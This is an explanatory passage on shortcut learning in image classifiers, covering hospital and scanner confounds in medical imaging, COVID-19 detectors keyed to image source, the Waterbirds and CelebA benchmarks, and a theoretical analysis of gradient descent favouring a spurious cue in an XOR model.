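The network trained on both systems looks excellent on the pooled test, with an AUC of 0.931. Within either hospital, however, it ranked patients about as well as the network trained on that hospital alone. Most of the apparent improvement comes from comparing patients at one hospital with patients at the other, where knowing the hospital helps a great deal. That knowledge is useless in Indiana, where the AUC fell to 0.815.

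That is still the highest figure in the Indiana column, so pooling the data did not obviously harm the network there. The problem was the pooled test, which greatly overstated how well the network would perform elsewhere. The Indiana figures are imprecise because they rest on only 39 cases of pneumonia. The 95% confidence interval for the 0.815 runs from 0.745 to 0.885.

The three systems differ in many ways besides the rate of pneumonia, so Zech and colleagues ran an experiment that varied only the rate within each system. They drew five cohorts of 20,000 patients, half from each of the two large systems, and kept the overall rate at 5%. The second column below gives the AUC of ranking by hospital alone, calculated as before.

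| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai / NIH | Hospital alone | Network, pooled test | Network, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the diagnosis was equally common at each training hospital, the network did as well in Indiana as on the pooled test. The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the network did on the pooled test. In Indiana, all four versions trained on unbalanced data scored below the balanced one. The size of that loss is uncertain because Indiana had only 39 cases, but the results are good evidence that the imbalance caused the network to rely on the hospital.

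A network that has recognised an image as coming from the NIH may give it a low pneumonia score, because pneumonia is rare in that collection. NIH patients who do have pneumonia are therefore at risk of being missed. They account for 1,353 images, or 0.9% of the two large collections combined.

Developing a separate model for each hospital might not solve the problem. Within Mount Sinai, a network correctly distinguished portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department in all 6,254 test images. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The researchers learned only afterwards that the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers and that the archive stored the emergency images with black and white reversed.

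### COVID-19 detectors and the source of the image

In 2020 many groups published networks that seemed to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays with high accuracy. They had usually taken images of infected patients from one source and images of uninfected patients from another. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt a typical dataset of this kind. Its 408 positive images came from a public repository that gathers figures from scientific publications and websites, and its 112,120 negative images came from the NIH. As in the tank story, two of the four combinations of source and diagnosis were missing, so any consistent difference between the sources perfectly separated infected from uninfected patients.

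The network did very well on held-out images from the same collection but lost half of its predictive performance on images from hospitals in Spain. DeGrave and colleagues tested two explanations other than shortcut learning. They checked whether the network was too complex, but simpler models had the same gap. They also checked whether the Spanish patients had tested positive without visible signs in their lungs, but the gap remained when they counted only patients in whom a radiologist had noted such signs.

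The researchers then looked for the cues using saliency maps, which sometimes highlighted the lungs but also highlighted the left-right markers, arrows that journal authors had drawn on the images, and the image edges. They also trained generative adversarial networks to alter an X-ray from one group until it resembled those in the other. These networks made the lungs cloudier or clearer, as a radiologist would expect, so the collection contained real signs of disease. But the networks also added or removed text markers and changed the brightness of the borders.

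DeGrave and colleagues tested whether the highlighted markers affected the model's predictions by swapping them between a positive and a negative image. The marker typical of positive images raised the predicted odds of COVID-19 and the other lowered them. Both effects were larger than those of swapping random patches of the same size. Moving the collarbone region to the top edge of the image also raised the odds, because patients in the two sources had stood or lain differently.

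DeGrave and colleagues also used images from a single region, taking two collections from Valencia, Spain, published by a shared research team. They still found a similar gap between performance on images from the same collections and performance on images from elsewhere. The negative images came from a single hospital and the positive ones from several, and the two sets dated from different periods. More importantly, every positive image still came from one collection and every negative image from the other. Making the sources more alike removes some of the differences between them, but a model can still use any detectable difference that always matches the label.

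Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021) independently found the same result in *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks*. They trained a network to distinguish German COVID-19 patients from NIH patients with other kinds of pneumonia. Its AUC was 1.00 on new images from those two sources and 0.38, worse than guessing, on images from other sources. When both training groups came from the Valencia region, the AUCs were 0.96 and 0.63. They had cropped every image to a box around the lungs to remove markers and borders, so the remaining cues must have been inside the box. They also point out that many earlier studies used children between one and five years old as the uninfected group, while the infected patients were over 40 on average, so a network could tell the groups apart by the size of the rib cage.

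It helps to have infected and uninfected patients from the same hospitals. In *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models*, Harkness, Frangi and colleagues (2024) retrained ten published designs on 20,515 X-rays from 25 British hospitals. The models performed comparably to radiologists on British patients but poorly on patients from Granada in Spain. They also failed routinely on mild cases and on patients with other lung diseases. The failure on mild cases is weak evidence of a shortcut, because an early infection may not show on an X-ray.

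A model that performs well at an outside hospital could still be relying on a shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues showed that networks can recognise a patient's sex, and whether the X-rays passed through the chest from the front or the back, in both of their image collections. If more men than women are infected in both places, or if staff in both places X-ray the sicker patients from the front, a shortcut based on these properties will still work at the outside hospital.

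### Chest drains, urgent orders and rulers

Researchers created the problem in the COVID-19 collections by how they combined data, but ordinary medical care can also create it within a single, carefully assembled collection.

A pneumothorax is a collapsed lung, with air between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors often treat it by inserting a tube, called a chest drain, to let the air out. They take further X-rays afterwards, and many of the images with the label "pneumothorax" therefore show a drain. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, examined a network trained on the NIH images. A radiologist looked through its mistakes and noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it had missed had no drain. The radiologist then labelled the drains in the test set:

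| Collapsed lungs in the test set | AUC |
|---|---|
| All | 0.87 |
| With a drain (80%) | 0.94 |
| Without a drain (20%) | 0.77 |

The overall figure of 0.87 matched the published performance of this type of network, so nothing about it looked wrong. But patients without a drain need the network most, because an untreated collapsed lung can be fatal. Patients with a drain already have a diagnosis and are usually out of danger.

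The difference between 0.94 and 0.77 does not by itself prove that the network relies on the drain. Doctors often leave a small collapse to heal without one, and a small collapse is harder to see, so the difference could also come from the size of the collapse. Testing this would require adding a drain to an image or removing one and checking whether the network's score changes, as DeGrave and colleagues did with the markers. Under either explanation, the network is worse at detecting a collapsed lung in patients without a drain.

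Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call this hidden stratification, meaning that a labelled class contains unlabelled subgroups with very different error rates. Shortcuts are only one cause, since some subgroups are also harder to see. For example, a network for hip fractures found 98.1% of all fractures but only 90.0% of the subtle ones.

Labelling the drains in the training images may help. Seah, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?*, tested a commercial product trained to recognise 124 findings, including drains. Its AUC for an ordinary collapsed lung was 0.981, and was not meaningfully lower for patients without a drain, with a drop of 0.05 as the limit. The largest drop was for patients who were not upright, the only tested subgroup that the developers had not labelled in training. This is consistent with the labels helping,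 but a collapsed lung is also harder to see when the patient is lying down. The evidence is weaker because the product's maker ran the study and the test images came from the same population as the training images.

A hip X-ray contains information about decisions that staff made before anyone examined the image. *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (Badgeley, Zech and colleagues, 2019) studied 23,602 hip X-rays from Mount Sinai, 3% of them with a fracture. The models could predict from the image alone which type of scanner was used (AUC 1.00), whether a doctor had marked the order as a priority (0.79), and whether there was a fracture (0.78).

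To find out how much of the 0.78 depended on the circumstances, the researchers changed the test set. For each of the 207 test images with a fracture, they picked an image without one that was as similar as possible in chosen respects. If the two groups match in age, symptoms and scanner, the model can't use any of these to tell them apart.

| Matched on | AUC |
|---|---|
| Nothing (random choice) | 0.77 |
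| Age and sex | 0.76 |
| Age, sex, body mass index, pain and recent fall | 0.67 |
| All of these and the hospital variables, such as scanner and priority | 0.52 |

After full matching, the model did no better than chance. Matching on age and sex alone, as some studies do, would not have revealed this failure. The model fails patients with a broken hip who arrive in untypical circumstances, perhaps without a reported fall, on a routine order and at a scanner used mostly for healthy hips.

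The model was also fairly weak. It took each X-ray at only 299 by 299 pixels, reduced the image to ten numbers before predicting a fracture, and had only 572 fractures to learn from. Badgeley and colleagues ran the same kind of test on a stronger Australian model, the one that missed some of the subtle fractures. Its AUC was 0.99 both before and after matching. Its developers had first trained a network to locate the hip joint, then cropped the image to the joint and kept it at 1024 by 1024 pixels. They also had twice as many images and a higher share of fractures. The test was less strict because Badgeley's team could match the Australian patients on fewer variables, but it suggests that a network relies less on circumstances when its input shows the fracture clearly.

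In dermatology, the shortcut may be a ruler. Winkler, Kommoss and colleagues (2021) tested how scale bars in close-up photographs of moles affect a network that detects melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. The network found between 87% and 95.7% of the melanomas whatever the scale bar. But with four of the scale bars, it recognised at most 43.9% of the harmless moles as harmless, and in the worst case none. Doctors also mark suspicious moles with surgical ink, and the same group reported in 2019 that these marks cause false alarms too. The rare combination here is a harmless mole with a ruler or an ink mark next to it, and a patient who has one may have an unnecessary operation.

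A cue that goes with harmless moles is more dangerous. In *Analysis and mitigation of equipment-induced shortcuts in AI models for laparoscopic cholecystectomy*, Protserov, Repalo and colleagues (2026) mention a well-known public collection in which colour charts appear only beside harmless moles. Earlier researchers confirmed the shortcut by inserting the charts into pictures of cancers. The rare combination here is a melanoma next to a colour chart, and a network that has learned the shortcut may miss the cancer.

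### When the cue is useful clinical information

Doctors read an X-ray better when they know the patient's history. A recent fall, for example, is a good reason to look harder for a fracture. One can therefore argue that a network that detects an urgent order or a portable scanner from the image is using legitimate evidence, and that removing this evidence would make the network worse on average. This argument is correct for some cues.

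A classifier should not use a chest drain as evidence of a collapsed lung, because the drain is inserted after the diagnosis. In the NIH test images, 20% of the collapsed lungs had no drain. If hardly any other patient has a drain, its absence is about five times as common among patients without a collapsed lung as among patients with one. The best classifier for this collection therefore divides the odds of a collapsed lung by five whenever an image shows no drain. But a patient who has just arrived in an emergency department has no drain whatever the diagnosis, so the classifier underestimates the odds fivefold for every new patient. An urgent order or a recent fall precedes the diagnosis, so a classifier can legitimately use either one.

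Badgeley and colleagues add that it matters who uses the output. A system that makes the decision alone can benefit from using the circumstances in which the X-ray was taken, and they think it doesn't matter whether anyone knows. If the system advises a radiologist, however, the radiologist may count the same evidence twice. Suppose 3% of hip X-rays show a fracture and an urgent order multiplies the odds by four. A radiologist who knows the order was urgent would estimate the probability of a fracture at 11%. If the network's score reflects only the urgency, and the radiologist mistakes it for a finding in the image, the odds rise fourfold again and the estimate becomes 33%.

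Badgeley and colleagues simulated such a radiologist with a formula that treats the network's score and the patient's data as independent. The formula's AUC was 0.84, compared with 0.86 for a model that received the image and the data together. With the hospital variables included, the AUCs were 0.90 and 0.91. The double counting lowered the AUC somewhat, but the combination still performed better than the patient's data alone.

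Whether a cue is acceptable is thus partly an empirical question. One test is whether the image improves on predictions made from the circumstances in which it was taken. In the hip study, the hospital variables alone predicted fractures with an AUC of 0.89, and adding the image did not improve the predictions, so a hospital could have predicted fractures equally well from its own records. A second test is whether the cue predicts the disease equally well at the hospital that will use the model, and at the point in a patient's care when the model will be used. Even then, the model has to be accurate enough on the rare patients, given how much a missed diagnosis would harm them. Average accuracy doesn't measure this, and neither does accuracy on a test set in which most patients have already been treated. The most direct evidence would come from a trial in which doctors diagnose new patients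 with and without the model.

Hospitals often lack the records for such checks. *Beyond Metadata* (2026), a paper on hidden subgroups, notes that clinically important failures do not always match the categories developers have recorded. It cites site-specific artefacts and variables in the care process as typical causes.

### Masked lungs, surgical tools and device fingerprints

Recent studies have found such cues in newer collections and in other kinds of imaging. In *Mask of Truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) looked for them using a map of the relevant anatomy, without a list of suspected cues. They took 93,203 chest X-rays from the Spanish collection that had supplied the negative images for the COVID-19 detectors, and trained networks to detect five conditions, including pneumonia, a collapsed lung and an enlarged heart. Some networks were trained on whole images, some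 on the lungs alone, and some on images with the lungs blacked out. Because the outline of a blacked-out lung can reveal a disease, one version covered the lungs with a plain rectangle.

With the rectangle in place, a network still detected pneumonia with an AUC of 0.74. A simple model given only the patient's year of birth and sex and the direction of the X-rays reached 0.60. A radiology resident with five years of experience looked at 35 examples of the five conditions in images without lungs and identified two. One was an enlarged heart, which remains visible when only the lungs are removed.

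This shows that the rest of the image contains usable cues, but a network that also has the lungs available might ignore them. Better evidence comes from the networks trained on whole images, which did better on images without lungs than on images of the lungs alone for all five conditions. Masking may explain part of this difference, because a pair of lungs on a black background looks less like a normal X-ray than a chest with the lungs removed. On images from the NIH, the networks trained on images without lungs mostly fell to AUCs near 0.5, as expected if the cues were specific to the Spanish collection. The networks trained on whole images did not do well there either, with AUCs between 0.56 and 0.72.

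The same team found a subtler case in photographs of the back of the eye. Doctors diagnose glaucoma from the size of the pale cup inside the optic disc relative to the whole disc. With the disc masked, the networks performed close to chance, so they seemed to rely on the disc. When the researchers enlarged the visible area around the disc in only one of the two groups, even the smallest enlargement raised the AUC of the network trained on discs to 1.0. The network was apparently sensitive to the size of the disc, which on its own does not indicate glaucoma. A heatmap would not have revealed this, because it would have highlighted the disc, which is the correct place to look.

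Surgeons who remove a gallbladder through small incisions work from a camera image, and cutting in the wrong place can injure the patient. Protserov and colleagues studied a network that colours the image to show where cutting is safe and where it is dangerous. They had 2,627 images from 289 operations at 136 institutions in 37 countries. Competent surgeons keep their instruments and light where it is safe to cut, so the instruments and light are a cue to the safe zone in almost any collection, even one that covers many countries.

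To test for this, the researchers chose 23 short video clips in which the instruments moved but the background hardly did. They compared the network's zones in pairs of frames, using a score that is 1 when the zones overlap perfectly. The average was 0.87 and the worst clip scored 0.67, so the zones partly followed the instruments. The researchers then brightened spots inside the predicted safe zone, and 5% of the pixels that the network had classified as dangerous changed to safe.

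Changing the training images reduced both effects. Pasting two pictures of real instruments at random positions into each image raised the average score to 0.91 and the lowest to 0.77. Pasting black shapes with the same outlines hardly helped, so the improvement did not come merely from covering parts of the image. After training with random bright spots, the share of pixels that switched from dangerous to safe fell to 1.5%. Accuracy on the ordinary test set hardly changed, as expected when nearly every test image contains the same cue.

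The rare case is an inexperienced surgeon who holds an instrument over the dangerous zone. The network is meant to prevent this mistake, but it may extend the safe zone to the instrument and so mark the dangerous spot as safe. Protserov and colleagues have not yet tested their network on operations by less experienced surgeons, so this is still a prediction based on the mechanism.

Using the same scanner model in every clinic does not remove the cues. Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026), in *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*, examined four devices of one model. Photoacoustic imaging sends laser pulses into the body and records the sound that tissue emits as it absorbs the light. Each device had its own pattern of noise, laser energy and faulty sensors. After the researchers corrected the visible artefacts, a network could still identify the device with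 an AUC of 1.0, or 0.98 from a patch of 3 by 3 millimetres, about 1% of the image.

Bender and colleagues then trained networks to detect peripheral artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries that supply the limbs, and varied the correlation between the disease and the scanning device. They measured this correlation with a coefficient φ, which runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 when there is no correlation. If half of the patients have the disease and each device scans half of the patients, a φ of −0.5 means that three quarters of them have one of the two common combinations of device and diagnosis. In the cows and camels example, the correlation between animal and background is much stronger, with a φ of 0.9.

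Training with the weaker link, −0.5, was enough to bias the network. It did well on test patients with the same or a stronger link, but its AUC fell steadily as the link weakened and reversed. It tended to classify patients imaged on one device as ill and those imaged on the other as healthy, so it was likely to miss an ill patient on the second device. When the link in training was perfect, the predictions depended entirely on the device. A network trained on patients for whom device and disease were unrelated performed about equally well in every test, although its images still contained the fingerprints.

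## Waterbirds: birds pasted onto matching and mismatching backgrounds

Hospital datasets contain only the combinations of patient, scanner and diagnosis that happened to occur, and researchers can't collect more examples of a rare one on demand. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019) avoided this problem in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by making the combinations themselves. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto pictures of water or land, so they could decide how often each kind of bird appeared on each background. Their dataset, Waterbirds, became a standard test for shortcut learning.

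### Two kinds of bird on two backgrounds

The birds come from the Caltech-UCSD Birds collection (CUB), which has photographs of 200 species and, for each photograph, a mask that marks the bird's pixels. Sagawa and colleagues labeled seabirds (such as albatrosses, gulls and terns) and waterfowl (such as mallards and grebes) as "waterbirds", and all other species as "landbirds". The backgrounds come from Places, a collection of scene photographs. The water backgrounds show oceans or natural lakes, and the land backgrounds show bamboo or broadleaf forests.

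In the training set, 95% of the birds of each kind are on the matching background:

| | Land background | Water background | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 | 3,682 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 | 1,113 |
| Total | 3,554 | 1,241 | 4,795 |

A rule that looks only at the background gets 3,498 + 1,057 = 4,555 of the 4,795 images right, or 95.0%, the same share as in the cow and camel example. But landbirds are more than three times as common as waterbirds here, so the background predicts the bird more reliably on land than on water. The odds are 62 to 1 for a landbird in a forest, but less than 6 to 1 for a waterbird over water. Training for average accuracy should therefore favor a model that needs much clearer evidence to recognize a gull in a forest as a waterbird than to recognize a sparrow over a lake as a landbird, so we would expect the model to do worst on waterbirds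 on land.

### A test set with a different mix

Sagawa and colleagues split each type of bird evenly between land and water backgrounds in the validation set, which developers use to choose settings, and in the test set. They did this to measure accuracy on the rare groups more precisely. With the training mix, a test set of 4,795 images would have only 56 waterbirds on land, and a measured accuracy of 60% could be off by 13 points in either direction. With an even split, there would be about 556 waterbirds on land, and the margin would shrink to 4 points.

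The plain average on such a test set no longer estimates how the model would do on new images with the training mix. Sagawa and colleagues therefore measure the accuracy in each group and weight it by the group's share of the training set:

average = (3,498 × A₁ + 184 × A₂ + 56 × A₃ + 1,057 × A₄) / 4,795

Here A₁ to A₄ are the accuracies for landbirds on land, landbirds on water, waterbirds on land and waterbirds on water. The background rule has a weighted average of 95.0% but gets 50% of the balanced test images right. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (Roder and Schweighofer, 2026) reports the plain share of correct answers instead, so its averages are not comparable with the older ones. The worst-group accuracy is the same under both conventions.

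Sagawa and colleagues point out that the balanced validation set makes the benchmark easier than most real problems. A validation set drawn as a random fifth of data with the training mix would contain only about 14 waterbirds on land. Even people who never look at the group labels benefit from the balanced set's information about the rare groups, because choosing the version of the model with the highest validation accuracy favours versions that cope with mismatched backgrounds.

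### Perfect on the training set, 60% on the worst group

Sagawa and colleagues took a ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network already trained on a large general collection of photographs, and trained it on Waterbirds in the standard way for 300 passes through the data. It classified every training image correctly, including all 56 waterbirds on land. On the test set, its weighted average accuracy was 97.3%, but its accuracy on the worst group was 60.0%.

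Waterbirds on land make up only 1.2% of the weighted average, so these errors lower it by less than half a point.

The likely reason is the memorisation of exceptions described earlier. A ResNet-50 has roughly 25 million adjustable numbers and only 56 pictures of waterbirds on land to memorise. It can learn the right label for a gull in a bamboo forest from a bent stem that appears in no other picture. A new picture of a gull in a forest won't have that stem, so the model may go by the forest and label the gull a landbird. Memorising does less damage in the large groups because the background usually matches the bird.

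Two further experiments support this explanation. In one, Sagawa and colleagues added a strong penalty on large weights, which kept the network from fitting every training image. In the other, they stopped training after one pass through the data.

| Standard training on Waterbirds | Average, test | Worst group, training | Worst group, test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 passes, usual settings | 97.3% | 100% | 60.0% |
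| Strong penalty on large weights | 95.7% | 35.7% | 21.3% |
| One pass | 93.8% | 7.1% | 6.7% |

After one pass through the training data, the network behaved much like the background rule. When it could not memorise the birds on mismatching backgrounds, it misclassified most of them even in training, because those errors added little to the average loss.

But the exceptions had some effect beyond memorisation, since accuracy on the worst test group was much higher after 300 passes than after one. Roder and Schweighofer tested this more directly by training one network on all the images and another without the 240 images from the two rare groups. Worst-group accuracy was 74.9% with the rare images and 33.4% without them. So the network learned something general from the rare images, but far less than its perfect training score suggests.

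Most of the network's reliance on the background was also unnecessary. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (Jo, Kim and Chae, 2025) lists a standard network with an average accuracy of 97.3% and a worst-group accuracy of 62.6%, and a repaired one with 97.0% and 90.2%. If the network had needed the background to tell the birds apart, raising worst-group accuracy by about 28 points would have lowered the average by more than 0.3 points.

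### Hair colour and gender in CelebA

Sagawa and colleagues ran the same experiment on CelebA, the collection of celebrity portraits with 40 yes-or-no attributes. The task is to decide whether a person has blond hair, and the spurious attribute is gender, which the collection records as male or not male. Nobody pasted anything here, so the imbalance is the one in the photographs:

| | Women | Men | Total |
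|---|---|---|---|
| Blond | 22,880 | 1,387 | 24,267 |
| Not blond | 71,629 | 66,874 | 138,503 |
| Total | 94,509 | 68,261 | 162,770 |

Gender is a weaker cue for hair color than the background is for bird type in Waterbirds. Most women and most men in the collection are not blond, so the best rule based on gender alone is to answer "not blond" for everybody, which is right 85% of the time. But 24% of the women are blond and only 2% of the men, so a network can improve its average accuracy by requiring more evidence to label a man blond than a woman.

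After standard training, the network had an average test accuracy of 94.8% and classified at least 99.9% of every training group correctly. In the test set, it recognised only 41.1% of the blond men (74 of 180), even though CelebA's smallest training group has about 25 times as many images as that of Waterbirds. Accuracy on rare groups evidently depends on more than the absolute number of rare examples, although the two tasks also differ in other ways, and the line between blond and not blond is vague.

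CelebA is also the clearer case of memorisation. With the strong penalty, the network classified 40.4% of the worst group correctly in training and 37.8% in testing. Without it, training accuracy on that group rose by about 60 points, but test accuracy rose by 3, which is within the sampling error for 180 portraits.

In *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) argue that researchers should stop using CelebA as a benchmark. An outside annotator assigned each person in the dataset one of two genders. Bell and colleagues think that linking these labels to hair colour reinforces views that could harm people who are non-binary or do not conform to gender norms. This objection doesn't affect the finding about memorisation, but it is a reason to look for the same effect in other data.

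### Wrong labels and stray birds

In *MaskTune*, Asgari Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues (2022) found two faults in Waterbirds. Some background photographs already contained birds, so an image labeled "landbird" could show both a landbird and a waterbird. They removed such images by hand. They also found landbirds labeled "waterbird", which they attributed to similar species names.

Jo and colleagues identify the three species as the Western Wood-Pewee, the Eastern Towhee and the Western Meadowlark. All three names contain the letters "tern", and terns are on the list of seabirds, so a careless text search may have caused the error.

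The training set has about 24 images per species, so about 70 of the 1,113 images labelled as waterbirds, or 6%, probably show landbirds. If the test set is similar, a model that recognised every bird perfectly would score only about 94% on "waterbirds on land". A model could score higher only by learning the wrong labels, which is possible because the training set contains them too. When Jo and colleagues corrected the labels, worst-group accuracy rose from 90.6% to 94.1% for group DRO, a method that trains for the worst group instead of the average.

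Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues report a much larger effect for standard training, crediting the corrected images for the rise from Sagawa and colleagues' 60% to their own 80.8%. The training procedure probably accounts for most of that rise, because Roder and Schweighofer got 74.9% with the original training counts. They trained on randomly flipped and cropped copies of the images and stopped when validation accuracy was best, whereas Sagawa and colleagues trained for all 300 passes on unaltered images.

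CUB itself has labelling errors. *Facing the Hard Problems in FGVC* (2020), a paper on telling similar categories apart, used corrected labels and dropped 252 photographs whose birds belonged to none of the 200 species. Such errors should matter less in Waterbirds, since mistaking one gull species for another does not change the label.

Pasting may cause further problems. An albatross pasted into a bamboo forest can have the wrong size and lighting for the scene. Every image has cut edges, so these should not reveal the label, but remnants of the original photograph could. If a mask is slightly too large, some of the original water stays around a duck. A duck photographed while swimming also has no visible legs, even when pasted onto a forest. Such cues would be present on every background and could raise a model's accuracy in all four groups without making it any better at recognising birds.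 A lake photograph may also show a wooded shore, which blurs the distinction between the two backgrounds.

### One image per species and a network that has seen birds before

Worst-group accuracy counts waterbirds on land as a single group, although they include pelicans, puffins and mallards. The waterbird label covers about 46 species, estimated from an average of 24 images per species, so the group's 56 training images show each species in a forest little more than once on average.

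Jo and colleagues tested how much the choice of species matters. In their version, the waterbirds on land are all waterfowl in training and all seabirds in the test, while seabirds still appear on water in training. Four existing repairs had worst-group accuracies between 89% and 91% on the ordinary benchmark, but between 79.1% and 91.7% on this version. Its labels were correct, which should have made it easier, so the change of species probably lowered accuracy somewhat more than a comparison of these figures would indicate. Accuracy on a group therefore depends partly on which members of the group were in the training set.

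Results also depend on the starting network, which is almost always a ResNet-50 pretrained on a large collection of everyday photographs, including many birds. Waterbirds therefore mostly tests which of its existing features a network comes to rely on, rather than what it would learn from 4,795 pictures alone. The pretraining may explain why Roder and Schweighofer's network still classified a third of the worst group correctly when every training image had a matching background. A network pretrained on other images, such as X-rays, might have much weaker bird features and rely more on the background.

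### Recent scores and what they can distinguish

Published scores for the same method vary a great deal:

| Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds | Standard training | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|
| Sagawa and colleagues, best settings | 63.7% | 91.4% |
| Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues, corrected images | 80.8% | 89.3% |
| Chakraborty and colleagues | 76.8% | 91.4% |
| Jo and colleagues | 62.6% | 90.6% |
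| Roder and Schweighofer | 74.9% | 82.2% |

The third row comes from *ExMap* (Chakraborty, Sletten and Kampffmeyer, 2024). A new method that scored 88% would beat group DRO in Roder and Schweighofer's experiments and lose to it in all the others. Comparisons therefore mean little unless the same team ran both methods with the same settings.

Waterbirds can still show that a good repair beats standard training, since the repair wins in every row, but it can barely distinguish the good repairs from one another. Jo and colleagues list five methods that use group labels, with scores between 89.2% and 90.8% on the original images. Sagawa and colleagues estimate a sampling error of 1.1 points for a score near 91%, so the order of those five could easily be chance. The best version of Roder and Schweighofer's method, which pastes the birds onto new backgrounds during training, reached 93.8%. Because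 of the mislabelled species, that is about the highest score possible for a model that recognises every bird.

Roder and Schweighofer made Waterbirds harder by removing the rare groups from the training set. Group DRO then fell to 27.6%, below standard training, while their own method still reached 92.2%. Their method had an advantage because they had marked the bird's position in 287 images.

A method that does well on Waterbirds may still do badly elsewhere. Bell and colleagues compared published results for a range of methods and found that the best one on Waterbirds was the second worst on NICO++, a collection of photographs of objects in varied surroundings. They also checked whether standard training fails on some group in each benchmark, whether different methods score differently on it, and whether its results agree with those from benchmarks that are difficult for the same reason.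 Waterbirds did well on all three checks. Its results also agreed with those from a copy they made with city and countryside backgrounds, so the results do not seem to depend on the original lake and bamboo backgrounds.

To measure how much of a task's difficulty comes from the shortcut, Bell and colleagues trained one model in the standard way and another with extra weight on small groups, and compared how well each predicted the worst group:

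K = log (likelihood of the worst group's labels under the reweighted model / their likelihood under the standard model)

K is high when discouraging the shortcut helps the worst group a lot. It was 2.39 for CelebA, 1.32 for Waterbirds and −0.47 for NICO++. The shortcut therefore seems to be a minor part of what makes NICO++ hard, which makes the conflicting rankings less surprising.

Bell and colleagues suggest that developers compute K for their own data and use the method that did best on the benchmark with the closest value. Compared with choosing by average score, this gave the best or joint-best result on five of eight datasets, but never by more than about two points. Waterbirds is also an easy case in one respect. *Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features* (2023) notes that Waterbirds and CelebA both have only two classes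 and a simple spurious feature that networks learn very early in training. Many repairs use early mistakes to find the rare groups, so they may work less well when a network learns the spurious feature late.

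## Why training picks the simpler cue: a small network analysed exactly

The networks trained on Waterbirds relied on the background more than they needed to. The reason is hard to trace through 25 million weights and thousands of photographs, so theorists use artificial data in which they know exactly how reliable and how complicated each cue is. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, Tyler LaBonte and Vidya Muthukumar prove that a small network trained on such data learns an easy cue that usually gives the right answer before it learns a harder cue that always does.

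### An exclusive-or with an easier cue beside it

Each input in their model is a list of d numbers, all +1 or −1. The label is +1 if the first two numbers differ and −1 if they are equal. This is the exclusive-or function (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two statements is true. The third number equals the label except in a fraction λ of the examples, and all the other numbers are coin tosses. The third number plays the part of the background in the cow and camel photographs, and the first two are like details of the animal that identify it only in combination. If λ is 10%, then 1,000 examples look like this:

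| First number | Second number | Label | Third number agrees | Third number disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | −1 | 225 | 25 |
| +1 | −1 | +1 | 225 | 25 |
| −1 | +1 | +1 | 225 | 25 |
| −1 | −1 | −1 | 225 | 25 |

The XOR rule gets all 1,000 examples right, and the rule "copy the third number" gets 900. The first number is useless on its own, because the 500 examples where it is +1 are split evenly between the two labels. The same is true of the second number.

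For numbers like these, a number's correlation with the label is the average of its product with the label. For the third number, that product is +1 in a fraction 1 − λ of the examples and −1 in the rest, so the correlation is (1 − λ) − λ = 1 − 2λ, or 0.8 here. The first and second numbers each have a correlation of 0.

These correlations decide what standard training does first. The usual training procedure is gradient descent. For each weight, the program calculates how the average loss would change if the weight were slightly larger, and it then moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Suppose the model is just a weighted sum of the d numbers and answers +1 when the sum is positive. The margin m of an example is its label times the model's output, so m is positive when the answer is right. With the loss that LaBonte and Muthukumar use, 2 ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ), each step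 is

change in weight i = η × average of (pull × label × number i), with pull = 2 / (1 + eᵐ)

The learning rate η sets the size of the steps. The pull is how much one example influences the step. It is 1 when the margin m is 0, about 0.1 when the model is confidently right (m = 3) and about 1.9 when it is confidently wrong (m = −3).

If all weights start at 0, every margin is 0 and every pull is 1, so the first step moves each weight by η times the correlation between its number and the label. With η = 0.05, the third weight moves to 0.04 and the first two stay at 0.

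A weighted sum can never compute XOR, however long the training lasts. LaBonte and Muthukumar therefore use a network with a layer of neurons. Each neuron forms its own weighted sum of the inputs, passes the sum on if it is positive and outputs zero otherwise (this function is called ReLU, written R below). The network multiplies each neuron's output by an output weight and averages the results. Four neurons are enough for XOR:

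½ × [R(x₁ − x₂) + R(x₂ − x₁) − R(x₁ + x₂) − R(−x₁ − x₂)]

The network could represent the correct rule, but it starts from small random weights, where training pushes it only weakly towards that rule. The inputs that begin +1, −1 and those that begin −1, +1 have the same label, and they push a neuron's first two weights in opposite directions. The pushes cancel unless the neuron is on for one input and off for the other. With d = 100, the other 98 numbers usually determine whether the neuron is on. For a neuron with typical starting weights, the pushes fail to cancel only about one time in nine. The push towards XOR is then about a tenth as strong as the push on the third weight.

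### How the shortcut grows and then holds the signal back

LaBonte and Muthukumar train the network on a fresh batch of examples at every step. The network never sees an example twice, so memorising exceptions plays no part here, although it mattered a lot on Waterbirds.

Training begins with sign alignment, which takes only a few steps. A neuron with a positive output weight should respond to a third number of +1, but its random starting weight for that number may be negative. Gradient descent pushes the weight towards the sign of the output weight until the two signs agree in every neuron.

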